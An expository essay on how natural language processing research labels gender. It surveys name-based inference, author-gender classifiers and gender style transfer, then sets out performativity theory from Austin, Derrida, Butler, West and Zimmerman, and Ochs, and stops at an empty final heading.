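# Gender as a social construct in natural language processing: the performativity argument and gender labels

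## Sex, gender and labels in language systems

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that builds programs to sort, search, translate and write human language. Researchers often label a text with a gender, usually "male" or "female", such as that of its writer or of a person it describes. Later programs use the stored label as a plain fact about the text, much like a date or a word count. Many gender theorists would object because they see gender as a social construct, meaning that shared conventions, which vary between places and periods, determine what the categories are and what people in each category should be like.

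### Sex, gender and gendered words

Sex is the classification of bodies by chromosomes, hormones and anatomy. Gender is the social category a person lives in, or that other people treat them as belonging to, along with the expectations attached to it. A registrar who writes "F" on a birth record is recording sex. *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (Cao and Daumé, 2019) illustrates gender with a hospital patient who hears that a nurse is coming, assumes the nurse is a woman, and forms expectations about the nurse's face, clothes and hair.

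Gender identity is a person's own sense of their gender. Gender expression is the dress, speech, writing and behaviour that others read as gendered. A woman who is sure of her gender may still write in a way that strangers take for a man's. A transgender person's gender differs from the sex on their birth record, while a cisgender person's matches it. A nonbinary person has a gender that is not, or not only, man or woman. Sex is not strictly binary either, since intersex people have bodies that do not meet the usual criteria for male or female.

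Everyday speech mostly treats sex and gender as the same thing. Larson (2017), in *Gender as a Variable in Natural-Language Processing*, calls the result the folk view of gender, the belief that gender is binary, unchangeable and determined by the body. Larson's example is a survey with the question "Gender?" and the answers "male" and "female", which are names for sexes. Specialists also disagree about the vocabulary. Cao and Daumé use "female" and "male" for gender, and remark that the custom of reserving those words for sex is open to dispute. The label "female" in a dataset could therefore record a person's body, social position or identity, or someone else's impression of them.

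Linguists also use "gender" in other senses. Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes that other words must agree with. These classes need not reflect sex or social gender; the Spanish for "the table", for example, is "la mesa", with a feminine article. English has no such system, though some linguists see traces of one. Lexical gender is gender that is part of a word's meaning, as in the English words "waitress", "mother" and "Mrs". Referential gender is the gender that a text gives to a particular person, mostly through "she" and "he" in English.

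In "Every son loves his parents", an example from Cao and Daumé, "son" is a gendered word, but it refers to no particular person whose gender one could check. A drag performer may be "she" on stage and "he" at home, so referential gender can change while the person stays the same. Many people who hear "My cousin is a librarian" will picture a woman, although neither noun is gendered. "Librarian" is a gender cue here, meaning a word, topic or habit of style that readers or programs associate with a gender. In English it is easy to mistake working out which name a pronoun refers to for working out the person's gender, and Cao and Daumé warn against this.

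### Whose gender the label describes

A gender label also has to refer to a particular person. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2020) separates the gender of the person spoken about, the person spoken to and the person speaking. For written text, these are the person described, the reader and the writer. In the paper's example, "Hey, John, I'm Jane!", the addressee gets one label and the speaker another.

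Dinan and colleagues trained one program only on speakers' gender. It averaged 78% accuracy when they tested it on the gender of speakers and 47%, about chance, when they tested it on the gender of people spoken about. Crowdworkers had rewritten the test sentences to make the gender obvious, so the figures are weak evidence about ordinary writing. They do suggest that the cues to a speaker's gender differ from the cues to the gender of the person being discussed.

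Fourth, a label may describe no actual person, as when a user asks a program to write *as* a woman or *as* a man. When Dinan and colleagues put a tag for a feminine speaker in front of a model's output, the model produced lines such as "Awwww, that sounds wonderful"; with the masculine tag it produced "You can do it bro!" A wrong label for a real writer misgenders that person, meaning that it classifies them as a gender that is not theirs. A requested voice has no writer to misgender, so the output can only be judged by whether it fits what readers expect women or men to sound like.

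### How a label enters a program

A dataset here is a table with one row for each text, and a label is an entry in a column other than the text column. Gender labels are one kind of attribute label, like labels for age, formality or whether a review is favourable.

A classifier is a program that takes in a text and returns a label. To make one, researchers give it texts that already have labels and adjust its internal numbers until its answers match those labels as often as possible. In logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds, each word has a weight. The program adds up the weights of the words in a text and converts the total into the probability of a label such as "female". Sikdar, Sachdeva and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Gender Signals and Performance in Online Product Reviews*, trained a logistic regression classifier on Amazon reviews. "Solid", "drive" and "game" raised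 the probability of "male", while "cute" and "love" raised the probability of "female".

They then trained a more powerful classifier that processed each review character by character. It matched the stored label on 75.2% of the reviews held back from training. Taking the majority of its predictions across all of a reviewer's reviews raised the figure to 82.2%. Accuracy here means agreement with the stored label, so if the label is wrong about the reviewer, a classifier that repeats the error is counted as correct.

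A language model writes text by assigning a probability to every word that might come next, given the words so far, or P(next word | words so far). The program picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After "The waitress picked up", a model trained on ordinary English would normally give "her" a far higher probability than "his". The model learns this association from its training sentences and doesn't need a stored gender label. Researchers can also add a label deliberately. *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer* (Subramanian, Lample and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that rewrites reviews in another style. The model receives the target gender as a symbol at the start of the output, so the probability of every later word depends on it.

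To study gender, a researcher has to operationalise it, that is, choose a proxy: something observable that stands in for the concept and can be counted. *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research* (Devinney, Björklund and Björklund, 2022) surveys the field and lists the proxies it found, including pronouns, first names, lists of gendered words, annotators' judgements and profile photographs. These do not all track the same concept. For example, a pronoun shows how a text refers to someone, while a photograph shows gender expression. Many of the surveyed papers never define gender, so readers have to infer from the proxy which concept was studied.

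### One review, three labels

Suppose a nonbinary customer posting as "Andrea M." buys a cordless drill and writes, "Solid little drill. Drives long screws without stalling. Love it." A researcher wants to fill in the gender column for this review.

One way to assign gender labels is to use people's names. Sikdar and colleagues looked up the first word of each Amazon user name in Gender-Guesser, a dictionary of more than 40,000 first names. They kept results of "male" or "female" and discarded "mostly male" and "mostly female". They also counted words such as "girl" and "dude". This gave them labels for a little over half of 20.9 million reviewers, in nearly equal numbers of men and women.

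"Andrea" is usually a woman's name in the United States and a man's name in Italy, so the gender a researcher assigns to it depends on which country's list they consult. An American list will label Andrea "female". *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025), a study of who writes papers with whom in computer science, argues that a name is a string of letters and that only cultural consensus gives it a gender. It also notes that name tools return only two genders. Gender-Guesser's entries come from public statistics on names and sex at birth, so it labels one Andrea's gender based on the sex of other people called Andrea. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024), a critique of the method, mentions that three of its authors are trans and have names that popular tools would probably fail to interpret.

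A second way to label gender is to use what reviewers enter about themselves. Hovy (2015), in *Demographic Factors Improve Classification Performance*, took labels from an optional gender field on the review site Trustpilot. If a reviewer had left the field empty, Hovy guessed gender from the first name, but only if at least 95% of that name's recorded uses in the language were for one gender. With these guesses included, 87% of Danish users and 47% of German users had a gender label. The labels therefore mix people's own answers with inferences about people who gave none.

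The entry in Andrea's row would depend on the form. If the form offers only "male" and "female", Andrea may pick one to get past the question, or may skip it and be labeled "female" by the name rule. If it offers more options, the entry could come close to Andrea's gender identity, which a label based on Andrea's name or prose cannot do. Larson examined a group of blog and social media studies that relied on profile settings and found that none reported which options the sites had offered or how many account holders had answered.

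The third way is to have someone read the review and guess the writer's gender. An annotator who sees "solid", "drives" and a mention of a power tool may well label the writer male. Sikdar and colleagues tried this with 300 reviews that already had a label based on the user name. They showed three volunteers only the text and took the majority verdict. It matched the name label for 204 reviews and contradicted it for 41, and the other 55 had no majority. The volunteers attributed 29 of the 132 reviews under men's names to women, but only 12 of the 168 under women's names to men.

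Three volunteers are a small panel, but a much larger one also had difficulty. *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard* (2014) reports an online game in which thousands of players guessed the gender of Twitter users from their tweets. More than 10% of those users did not write in the way the crowd associated with their sex. In the Amazon test, a contradiction does not show which label is wrong, because neither the dictionary's label nor the volunteers' came from asking the reviewer.

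Whether gender labels inferred from user names are suitable depends on the research question. Sikdar and colleagues showed six people 500 of the user names that the dictionary had labelled, and the majority guess agreed with the dictionary for 490 of them. This is good evidence that the dictionary captures how people read names. It suited their study of how shoppers respond to a reviewer's apparent gender, where they say perception matters more than how the user identifies. Someone using the same labels to study whether women and men write differently would need them to reflect how the users identify.

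Gender labels from one project are also reused in others. Subramanian and colleagues labelled the gender of reviewers on Yelp, a site for rating restaurants and other businesses, but did not do so for Amazon because too many user names were missing from their list of gendered names. Dinan and colleagues then used a gender classifier from that Yelp work to label reviewers, and kept only the reviews on which it was very confident. That step would probably remove a review like Andrea's, which has cues pointing both ways. They trained their own classifier partly on the remaining reviews and used it to tag 250,000 Reddit comments by gender. The model that produced "You can do it bro!" was trained on those tagged comments.

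Defenders of fixed gender labels argue that the labels track a real and mostly stable difference between people closely enough to be useful, and that without them nobody could show that a system treats women worse than men. Critics who see gender as performative, a pattern of repeated acts under social norms, reply that the labels misdescribe what they record and may reinforce those norms. Others would replace the labels with categories that people declare for themselves, or assign no gender at all.

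## The case for treating gender as a fixed variable

Researchers who use fixed gender labels mostly defend them as useful. Programs can predict the labels from writing far more accurately than chance, and researchers can apply the labels to authors who are dead, anonymous or too numerous to survey.

### Predicting an author's gender from a text

Author classification is the task of inferring something about a writer from the text alone. Koppel, Argamon and Shimoni (2002), in *Automatically Categorizing Written Texts by Author Gender*, tried to infer gender from published books and articles. Most earlier research on how women and men use language covered speech or informal writing such as student essays, and some researchers had argued that formal prose should show no difference.

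The texts came from the British National Corpus, a collection of modern British English in which 920 documents had labels for both genre and the author's gender. Women and men don't write equal amounts in every genre, so a program might score well by recognising science writing, for example, and labelling all of it "male". To prevent this, Koppel and colleagues took every document by whichever gender had fewer in each sub-genre and randomly selected an equal number by the other. That left 566 documents, half of them by women, averaging about 34,000 words each.

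Next they turned each document into 1,081 numbers, or features. Of the features, 405 were the frequencies of function words, grammatical words such as "the", "with" and "not" that appear whatever the topic. The rest were the frequencies of parts of speech, singly and in runs of two or three, such as the preposition, article and noun in "above the table". They left out words like "engine" or "wedding" because they wanted to detect style rather than subject matter.

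As in logistic regression, each feature has a weight, and the program adds up the weighted features. It predicts "female" if the total is above zero and "male" otherwise. When a prediction differs from the stored label, the program adjusts the weights, with the largest changes for the features most prominent in that document. It keeps going through the documents until every prediction matches its label or until 100 passes bring no improvement.

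A program can get its training texts right by memorising their quirks, so it has to be tested on other texts. The researchers split the documents into 56 groups of about ten, trained on 55 groups and tested on the one left over, and repeated this until every group had been tested. Over ten such runs, the program matched the gender label 77.3% of the time. Accuracy rose to 79.5% when they trained and tested on fiction alone and to 82.6% on non-fiction alone, though a program trained on one kind did barely better than chance on the other. Random guessing on 566 evenly split documents would rarely score above 55%, so the program had almost certainly found a real pattern in this corpus.

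With only eight features indicating each gender, accuracy was still 76.8% on fiction and 79.1% on non-fiction. In fiction, "a", "the" and "as" counted towards a male author, and "she", "for", "with" and "not" towards a female one. Some of these differences are slight. In non-fiction, women used "with" about 68 times per 10,000 words and men about 57 times. The largest difference, in the use of "she", is less clearly a matter of style. The word appears 139 times per 10,000 words in women's fiction and 67 times in men's, probably in large part because more of the characters in women's fiction are women. A companion analysis, *Gender, Genre, and Writing Style in Formal Written Texts*, also found that pronouns and certain noun modifiers separated the two groups.

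Later researchers also predicted gender from quite different writing. Chen, Zheng and Du (2020), in *Listener's Social Identity Matters in Personalised Response Generation*, trained classifiers on replies from Weibo, a Chinese social media site, and reached an F1 of 0.85 at telling male from female users. F1 is a score out of 1 that falls when a classifier gives wrong labels or misses cases it should have found. The classifiers needed twenty replies joined together as input, because a single post usually has few signs of its writer's gender. Studies commonly find that the label is fairly predictable from a lot of text and much less so from a sentence.

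### Rewriting a sentence as the other gender

Text style transfer uses the label in the opposite direction. The system takes a sentence t and a target style s, and produces a new sentence t′ that has that style and keeps the meaning of t. To do this, it learns the distribution p(t′ | s, t). For gender, s is either "male" or "female".

Reddy and Knight (2016), in *Obfuscating Gender in Social Media Writing*, built a simple version that swaps one word at a time. Their labels came from first names. They looked up Twitter and Yelp users in the US government's list of baby names for 1990, kept a name if more than 80% of the babies who had it were of one gender, and discarded everyone else. After balancing, they had about 433,000 Yelp users and 946,000 Twitter users. They then scored how strongly each word w goes with a target label y, compared with the other label y′:

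Assoc(w, y) = nPMI(w, y) − nPMI(w, y′)

Normalised pointwise mutual information (nPMI) measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would if unrelated. If a word's score is negative, the program looks for a word with a similar meaning and a higher score that also fits the neighbouring words. It changed "Took my friend here" to "Took my buddy here", which switched the classifier's prediction from female to male. It also changed "I like burgers a lot" to "I like paninis a lot", which switched the prediction from male to female but also changed the opinion expressed.

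The classifier gave 25% of the original Yelp reviews the opposite gender's label, and 65% after the program had changed fewer than 5% of the words. Reddy and Knight did not ask readers to judge the rewrites, so these figures show only how the changes affected a classifier's labels.

Later systems rewrite whole sentences with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder is a network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and the decoder generates a new sentence from those numbers. Prabhumoye, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2018), in *Style Transfer Through Back-Translation*, first translate the English sentence into French, since earlier research had found that translation blurs the traces of an author's gender. An encoder then processes the French, and one of two decoders writes the English, depending on whether the user wants "male" or "female" style. During training, a separate classifier scores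 the decoder's output, and the system tries to minimise

L = L_recon + λL_class

The first term is large when the decoder fails to reproduce the sentence's content, and the second is large when the classifier does not predict the intended gender. The weight λ sets how much the second term counts.

These researchers reused Reddy and Knight's Yelp labels. They removed sentences they considered neutral, such as "thank you", and any sentence whose estimated probability of coming from one gender was below 0.7. This makes the task easier, but the decoders then train on the sentences that best fit the expected pattern.

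Subramanian and colleagues train their review-rewriting system to rewrite a sentence with new attributes and then recover the original from its own rewrite, which discourages it from discarding the content. In one of their published examples, a man's post, "Gotta say that beard makes you look like a Viking", becomes "Gotta say that hair makes you look like a Mermaid" in the "female" version. The rewrite keeps the sentence's structure but swaps one stock figure for another, which suggests how a generator could exaggerate the cues it has picked up.

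Gender was hard to transfer. Prabhumoye and colleagues' classifier was 82% accurate on real sentences but gave the intended label to only 57% of the rewrites. A rival system scored 60%, though human judges thought it preserved meaning less well. Subramanian and colleagues got 59% on Yelp, where copying the input unchanged would score 50%. The same system reached about 87% when changing a review's sentiment. A defender could reasonably attribute the poor gender results to early technology, but they might also mean that a typical sentence has little gendered style to change.

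### Why the field treats gender as biological

Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger (2021), in *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text*, surveyed style transfer research and concluded that it treats gender and age "as biological facts". They note that the labels are discrete, so a text can only be changed from male to female or back. They attribute this to the available datasets, in which gender is typically inferred from authors' names, and add that research on author traits in general treats gender and age the same way.

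Their classification of styles helps explain why a fixed label seemed natural. Formality is an intended style, since writers choose to be more formal with a judge than with a friend. Gender is classed as unintended, one of the stable traits that writers reveal without trying to. Work on these traits assumes that people write spontaneously and don't disguise themselves. On that assumption, the gender label describes the person and can be applied to every sentence the person writes. In one example that the survey reprints, a restaurant "making very solid food" becomes "a cute spot that's making me very happy" when the label changes from male to female.

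The researchers who built these systems often knew they were simplifying. Reddy and Knight say that their two labels correspond to biological sex and may not reflect how users perform gender online. Prabhumoye and colleagues note that gender may lie on a spectrum, and say they used two values because no corpus had continuous ones. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Revision in Continuous Space*, likewise cite the lack of corpora with other labels. This reason is honest but rather circular, because a corpus labeled from a list of boys' and girls' names could not have a third value.

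The case for a fixed label does not depend on biology. Khan Mohammadi and Mirroshandel (2020) base *PGST*, a system that rewrites English and Persian text by gender, on "deeply rooted variations" between men's and women's language. They suggest that these variations may come from differences in women's and men's social and psychological circumstances. If so, gender could be entirely social in origin and still be stable enough in most adults to work as a variable, much as native language does.

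### How accurate are labels taken from names?

Much of this work relies on names, so its defence depends partly on how well names predict gender. For example, in *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar–Postwar Transition*, Sakai, Kwak and colleagues (2025) studied how strongly Japanese books and magazines from 1900 to 1998 associated women with home, work and politics. To learn whose writing the collection contained, they had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, infer the book authors' gender from their names.

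Sakai and colleagues report an average accuracy of 0.937 on four datasets of names, with 50 male and 50 female names sampled from each, or about 25 errors in 400 names. They measured accuracy against the gender that the datasets attach to each name. They did not check those labels against the writers themselves, so a woman who published under a man's name would count as a man, and an accuracy figure of this kind would not reveal the mistake. The result is good evidence that the model can distinguish Japanese names that are usually men's from those that are usually women's.

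Accuracy also depends on which names the test includes. An earlier comparison had put the error rate of NamSor, a commercial tool, at around 2%. *Do more heads imply better performance?* (2026), a study of scientific teams that used NamSor, checked it against a list of names that other researchers had compiled by hand. The two agreed for 337 of 384 authors, an error rate of about 12%. In *Measuring and Analyzing Subjective Uncertainty in Scientific Communications*, Shao and Sourati (2025) examined whether men and women hedge their conclusions differently. Their name model scored an F1 of 0.76 on US baby names that it had not trained on. They kept the model's estimated probability that each name was male rather than assigning each author to a category, which at least keeps the model's uncertainty in the analysis.

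Some studies try to reduce errors by requiring agreement between sources. *Gender Differences in Research Topic and Method Selection* (2026) accepts a label if at least two of three name datasets give it, and its researchers looked up the remaining authors by hand. *The Legibility Gap* (2026) compares four inference tools and takes their similar results as a sign that its findings don't depend on any one of them. Comparing sources is a sensible precaution against a bad name list, but it can't correct an error that the sources share, such as labeling a man as a woman because nearly everyone else with his name is a woman. *The Legibility Gap* warns that any name tool can be wrong about an individual.

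### What the labels make possible

For many purposes, though, being wrong about individuals may not matter much. *The Tilted Playing Field for Women in Science* (2026) defends first-name inference as a practical way to describe "aggregate gender patterns" when nobody has asked the scientists. Some simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose that a sample has equal numbers of women and men, and that a tool labels both correctly with probability a. The group labelled "female" then contains a share a of women and a share 1 − a of men, and the reverse holds for the group labelled "male". For anything that a researcher measures,

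observed gap = (2a − 1) × true gap

If gender labels are 90% accurate and the errors are random, a true gap of 10 percentage points between women and men would appear as a gap of 8. Random labelling errors therefore tend to shrink differences rather than create them, so a gap measured with noisy labels is probably at least as large in reality.

The argument holds only if labeling errors are unrelated to what the study measures, which is often not the case when gender is inferred from names. *The Effect of Gender Diversity on Scientific Team Impact* (2025) used a tool that performs poorly on Chinese and Korean first names, so it excluded authors with the most common surnames from those countries. *Systemic Gendered Citation Imbalance in Computer Science* (2026) varied its confidence threshold by country and year of first publication, aiming for at least 90% accuracy everywhere. *Researcher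 Population Pyramids* (2025) did something similar and left doubtful names unassigned, but still labeled 14.7 million researchers in 58 countries. These are improvements, but the conclusions apply best to people whose names the tools can classify.

No questionnaire could have produced data on that scale, and the writers of older texts are often no longer alive to answer one. Without inferring gender from names or biographical records, a historian could say very little about how many authors in a collection from 1900 were women. The historian would then find it hard to tell whether a change in how books described working women reflected a change in attitudes or in who was writing. An imperfect label seems clearly better than none here, as long as the historian says where it came from.

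Labels also help researchers notice and correct unbalanced samples. Koppel and colleagues could balance their corpus only because they knew which documents women had written, and an audit of whether a system treats women worse also needs some way to sort people by gender. Prabhumoye and colleagues cite evidence that YouTube's automatic captions have higher error rates for women, and suggest using style transfer to generate balanced training data. This part of the defence is weaker, because a system that produces the intended label 57% of the time would be a poor source of extra women's sentences. Its successes would also be the sentences that a classifier already attributes to women.

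A shared set of labels also makes studies comparable. *Style Transfer Through Multilingual and Feedback-Based Back-Translation* (2018) reused the gender task from Prabhumoye and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues used the same Yelp dataset. When Liu and colleagues reran Prabhumoye and colleagues' system, it scored 60.3%, close to the 57% originally reported. Their own system scored up to 79.9%, as measured by a classifier that was 83.1% accurate on real reviews. If each team had defined gender differently, the higher score could have come from either a better method or labels that were easier to predict. The comparison ranks the methods fairly even if some reviewers are mislabeled.

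Privacy is perhaps the best argument for the binary label. Advertisers and governments can profile people from their writing whether or not they have stated a gender. Reddy and Knight cite a study in which Google showed fewer advertisements for high-paying jobs to users profiled as female, and they mention women who try to pass as men in online forums to avoid harassment. They assume that most profilers sort people into two genders, so a tool for evading them has to predict which words such a profiler treats as male or female. In this case, the label describes the profiler's categories rather than the user's gender.

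The same tool can also help people who want a classifier to recognise their gender. When Reddy and Knight's program strengthened the gender cues in Yelp reviews, the classifier's accuracy rose from 75% to 88%. They tested the program only on a simple word-counting classifier trained on similar data, so it might do much worse against a commercial profiler. They also consider users who would rather not be read as either gender, for whom the classifier would ideally be right 50% of the time.

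## The argument that gender is performed

Researchers who use fixed labels mostly assume that writers already have a gender, which then shows in their writing. The philosopher Judith Butler (1988), in *Performative Acts and Gender Constitution*, argued instead that people come to have a gender by repeatedly walking, dressing and speaking in certain ways, under pressure from other people. On this view, a gender inside them does not cause these acts. The thesis is called performativity, a term from the philosophy of language.

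### Saying something as a way of doing it

Austin (1962), in *How to Do Things with Words*, points out that some sentences perform an action rather than describe anything, though philosophers had long treated sentences mainly as descriptions. His examples include saying "I do" at a wedding, naming a ship, leaving a watch to a brother in a will, and betting sixpence that it will rain tomorrow. Saying the words of the bet makes the bet rather than reporting one that already exists, so it would be odd to ask whether they are true. Austin calls such an utterance a performative. He contrasts it with a constative, such as "It rained yesterday", which describes something and can be false.

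The right words perform an act only in the right circumstances. A passer-by who smashes a bottle on a ship and shouts a name hasn't named the ship, because nobody appointed them to. A man who already has a wife can't marry again by saying "I do", and a bet needs someone to accept it. Austin adds that the speaker must be serious, so he excludes words spoken by an actor or written in a poem, which he regards as dependent on ordinary uses of language.

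Derrida (1972), in *Signature Event Context*, objects to leaving out the actor. An actor can say "I do" on stage because the formula is repeatable, and a real wedding depends on the same repeatability. A bride who made her vow in private sounds she had invented would not be married, because the guests have to recognise her words as another instance of a familiar formula. Even a sincere speaker is therefore in a sense quoting. Similarly, a signature marks one person's act on a single occasion, but it counts as a signature only because that person could write it again, which also means that somebody else could forge it.

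Derrida argues that a speaker's intention alone doesn't determine what an utterance does, though he doesn't deny that speakers have intentions or that weddings differ from plays. He also argues that every repetition happens in a new setting, where the words may mean something else.

Two of these ideas carry over to gender. Someone can bring something about while seeming only to report it, and the act works because it repeats a convention older than the person acting. A midwife who announces "It's a girl" is describing a baby's body, but she also starts a long series of acts, from the choice of a name to praise for looking pretty. Butler made the link to citation explicit only in the 1990s. The 1988 essay mentions speech acts briefly and relies more on theatre, anthropology and phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience from the first-person point of view.

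### Butler's argument in five premises

Butler starts from Simone de Beauvoir's remark that one is not born a woman but becomes one. Beauvoir was separating sex from the social meaning of being a woman. Butler asks what the becoming consists of, and answers that it consists of acts. Butler never sets the argument out in steps, but it can be reconstructed from the essay and later books as five premises:

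1. People repeat gendered acts. No single act gives anyone a gender.
2. Other people reward acts that fit the norms for a person's supposed sex, and punish acts that don't.
3. Constant repetition makes gender look like an inner cause of the acts.
4. We can explain the acts without supposing that a gender came first.
5. Each act either renews the norms or shifts them a little.

Butler concludes that gender is the pattern of acts itself, not something underlying them. The pattern lasts only as long as people repeat it, so they could change it by acting differently.

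To support the first premise, Butler compares gender to a script that outlives the actors who use it. A girl who learns to sit with her knees together did not invent the rule, and she will probably pass it on. On Butler's account, an act is feminine because of the history of earlier acts, which each generation inherits. The comparison therefore also answers the worry that it is circular to say acts make gender, since something must first make an act feminine.

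A man in a dress illustrates the second premise. An audience may applaud him on stage, but he may provoke fear or violence if he sits down next to someone on the bus home, because people there can't tell themselves that it is only an act. In a preface added in 1999 to *Gender Trouble* (Butler, 1990), Butler describes an uncle who spent his life in an institution because of his unusual anatomy, and gay cousins who had to leave home. Anecdotes like these can't show how common such punishment is, but few of Butler's critics deny that it happens.

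The claim that repetition creates the appearance of an inner cause comes partly from a story by Franz Kafka, in which a man waits outside the door of the law and his waiting gives the law its authority over him. Butler suggests that people similarly expect to find a gendered essence, then take every gendered gesture as evidence of it. Grammar encourages this mistake. Butler cites Friedrich Nietzsche, who observed that we say "lightning flashes" as though the lightning were one thing and the flash something it did.

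The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which Butler states strongly: "There is no gender identity behind the expressions of gender". Butler supports it by considering traits that don't fit a person's supposed gender. When a man does something feminine, people usually treat it as a quirk of someone who is still a man underneath. Nothing he does could then be evidence against his having a masculine core. Butler concludes that the core is superfluous, because it explains nothing beyond what his traits and the social rules about which traits belong together already explain.

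This last step is weak because something can exist even if we don't need it in an explanation. For example, teachers used to punish children for writing with their left hands, and many left-handers learned to write with their right. Their writing was a repeated act under social norms, and an observer might have taken it for a natural preference. But those children still had a prior disposition to use their left hands, which the norms opposed. Premises 1 to 3 could therefore all be true of gender even if some people also have a gender identity that their acts didn't create.

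The fifth premise explains how gender can change. In *Bodies That Matter*, Butler (1993) takes the need for constant repetition as a sign that bodies never fully comply with the norms. Women who wore trousers once broke the rules in many offices, but enough women wore them that hardly anyone now notices. In the 1999 preface to *Gender Trouble*, Butler also warns that repetition can turn a subversive act into a cliché, especially if subversion sells.

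If the argument succeeds, nobody's gender can be fake, because there would be no original for a person's acts to match. Butler therefore says that the gender of the man on the bus is as real as that of the passengers who stare at him.

### Performativity and a chosen performance

Butler's 1993 book rejects the view, which many readers had attributed to Butler, that people choose a gender each day. It describes someone who wakes up, picks a gender from the wardrobe, wears it until evening and hangs it up again. Butler objects that this person would have to exist without a gender before choosing one. But others treated us as girls or boys before we could choose anything, and that treatment helped form the person who now chooses.

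Performativity is the process through which people come to be, and to see themselves as, women or men. It lasts longer than a performance, which has a beginning and an end and is put on by someone who can stop. Butler defines performativity as a practice of repetition and citation that produces the effects it names, not as a single deliberate act. Larson later summarised this sense of the term for language researchers.

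Gender is again comparable to a native language. People don't choose their native language and can't drop it by deciding to. It exists only because people keep speaking it, and it changes because they never repeat it quite exactly. Butler's theory gives no reason to expect gender to be easy to change, although "constructed" is often taken to mean that.

Butler was partly responsible for the misreading. Butler admitted in 1999 that *Gender Trouble* sometimes reads as if gender were a self-invention and wavers between a linguistic and a theatrical idea of performativity. The book's discussion of drag caused particular confusion. Butler says that drag, which readers took as a model of political resistance, was an example about perception. Someone who sees "a man dressed as a woman" has decided, usually from clothes and a guess about anatomy, that the man is real and the woman is an illusion.

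### Being answerable to other people

A year before Butler's essay, the sociologists West and Zimmerman (1987) published *Doing Gender*, which presents a similar theory that relies much more on observation. They distinguish between sex, sex category and gender. Sex depends on biological criteria that a society has agreed on, such as genitals or chromosomes. Sex category is what people take someone to be in everyday life, almost always without checking those criteria. Gender, which they define more narrowly than most writers do, is the activity of managing one's behaviour to suit one's sex category.

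People assign sex categories with what West and Zimmerman call an "if-can" test: if they can see someone as a woman, they do, unless something clashes. West and Zimmerman quote a customer who considered a computer shop clerk's facial hair, chest, shoulders, hands and voice but still could not tell whether the clerk was a woman or a man. Not knowing disturbed the customer enough that they could still describe the visit a couple of years later.

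West and Zimmerman's main case is Agnes, a transgender woman whose story the sociologist Harold Garfinkel had published in 1967. She was raised as a boy and began living as a woman at 17. She learned some of the rules from her fiancé's complaints about other women, such as not sunbathing on the front lawn and not insisting on having her own way. West and Zimmerman think she had to work out deliberately what most women do without thinking about it, not that she was faking what other women do naturally.

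The central idea is accountability, which means that other people can judge almost anything a person does as the act of a woman or of a man. In one example from the 1940s, a woman designed an aeroplane. By custom, the designer went on the first flight and then gave a dinner for the men who had worked on the plane. Her colleagues urged her not to fly, but she did, and she also paid for the dinner. She left after the first round of toasts, "like a lady". Although she had broken one rule, she was still accountable for how ladylike she was. Sarah Fenstermaker, a sociologist who later developed the theory with West, calls accountability the theory's "driving force" in Degele and Bethmann's *Interview with Sarah Fenstermaker*.

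Children learn to perform gender early. West and Zimmerman describe a boy of four and a half who was trying to unfasten a necklace at preschool. An adult asked if he wanted to wear it, and he said it was for girls. She suggested that he could pretend to be a king, since kings wear necklaces. He answered that he was a boy, not a king.

These cases support Butler's second premise by showing how ordinary people enforce gender on one another. They also expose a difficulty because, as West and Zimmerman point out, others may find a woman unfeminine and still see her as a woman. If gender consisted only of a person's own acts, a woman who acted masculine enough would become a man. In practice, people criticise her *as a woman*. The pattern of acts must therefore include what other people do, above all how they classify her. Butler allows for this, saying that both acts and the way others perceive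 them settle what a body means socially, but the comparison with acting makes this easy to miss.

Most of the evidence consists of anecdotes and American studies from the 1980s or earlier, which illustrate the theory better than they test it. Obeying a norm and defying it both count as doing gender, so it is hard to think of behaviour that would refute the theory. It does imply at least one prediction, that some differences between women and men should shrink where people are less accountable for acting as their sex category requires. West and Zimmerman expect legal equality to weaken that accountability.

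West and Zimmerman say that gender is something people produce in their interactions with each other, not a set of traits or a variable. This view challenges the use of fixed gender labels. The two criticise survey researchers who record a respondent's gender from the sound of a voice on the telephone, because those researchers treat gender as a property of one person.

### How a way of speaking comes to sound feminine

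These norms also apply to speech. West and Zimmerman cite Pamela Fishman's 1978 study of conversations between heterosexual partners. The women had to ask more questions than the men, fill more silences and work harder to get their partners' attention. Fishman thought people overlooked this work because they saw it as part of what women are.

The linguist Elinor Ochs gave a more general account in *Indexing Gender* (1992). To index something is to point to it, as smoke points to fire. Few features of speech index a speaker's gender directly. Most index a stance, such as doubt or warmth, or a role, such as mother or teacher, and they index gender only because people associate that stance or role with women or with men.

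Ochs's best-known examples are *wa* and *ze*, two Japanese words that speakers can put at the end of a sentence. Textbooks often describe *wa* as women's language and *ze* as men's. On Ochs's analysis, *wa* directly conveys gentle emphasis and *ze* coarse emphasis. Gentleness is a norm for women in Japan, so *wa* comes to sound feminine. English tag questions work in a similar way. "It's cold, isn't it?" may express uncertainty, invite a shy guest to talk or press a witness in court, and only some of these uses sound feminine.

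Penelope Eckert's research in a high school near Detroit shows why the intermediate step matters. The students divided themselves into "jocks", who built their lives around school activities, and "burnouts", who looked to the city and to jobs. The two groups also pronounced vowels differently, and for several vowels the difference was larger between jock girls and burnout girls than between jock boys and burnout boys. An average for "girls" would have combined the two most different groups in the school. Eckert later argued that a single feature can have a range of related meanings. Saying "workin'" instead of "working" may sound relaxed, uneducated or friendly, depending on who says it and who is listening.

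Mary Bucholtz and Kira Hall generalised from research of this kind in *Identity and Interaction* (2005). They argue that identity emerges from what people do in interaction, and that linguists should stop treating it as the source of how people talk. Their view is close to Butler's, but it concerns social identity in conversation and leaves open whether speakers also have a private sense of their gender. The indexing account depends only on the claims about repetition, enforcement and change, so a linguist could accept all of it and still reject premise 4.

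### Parody, law and justice

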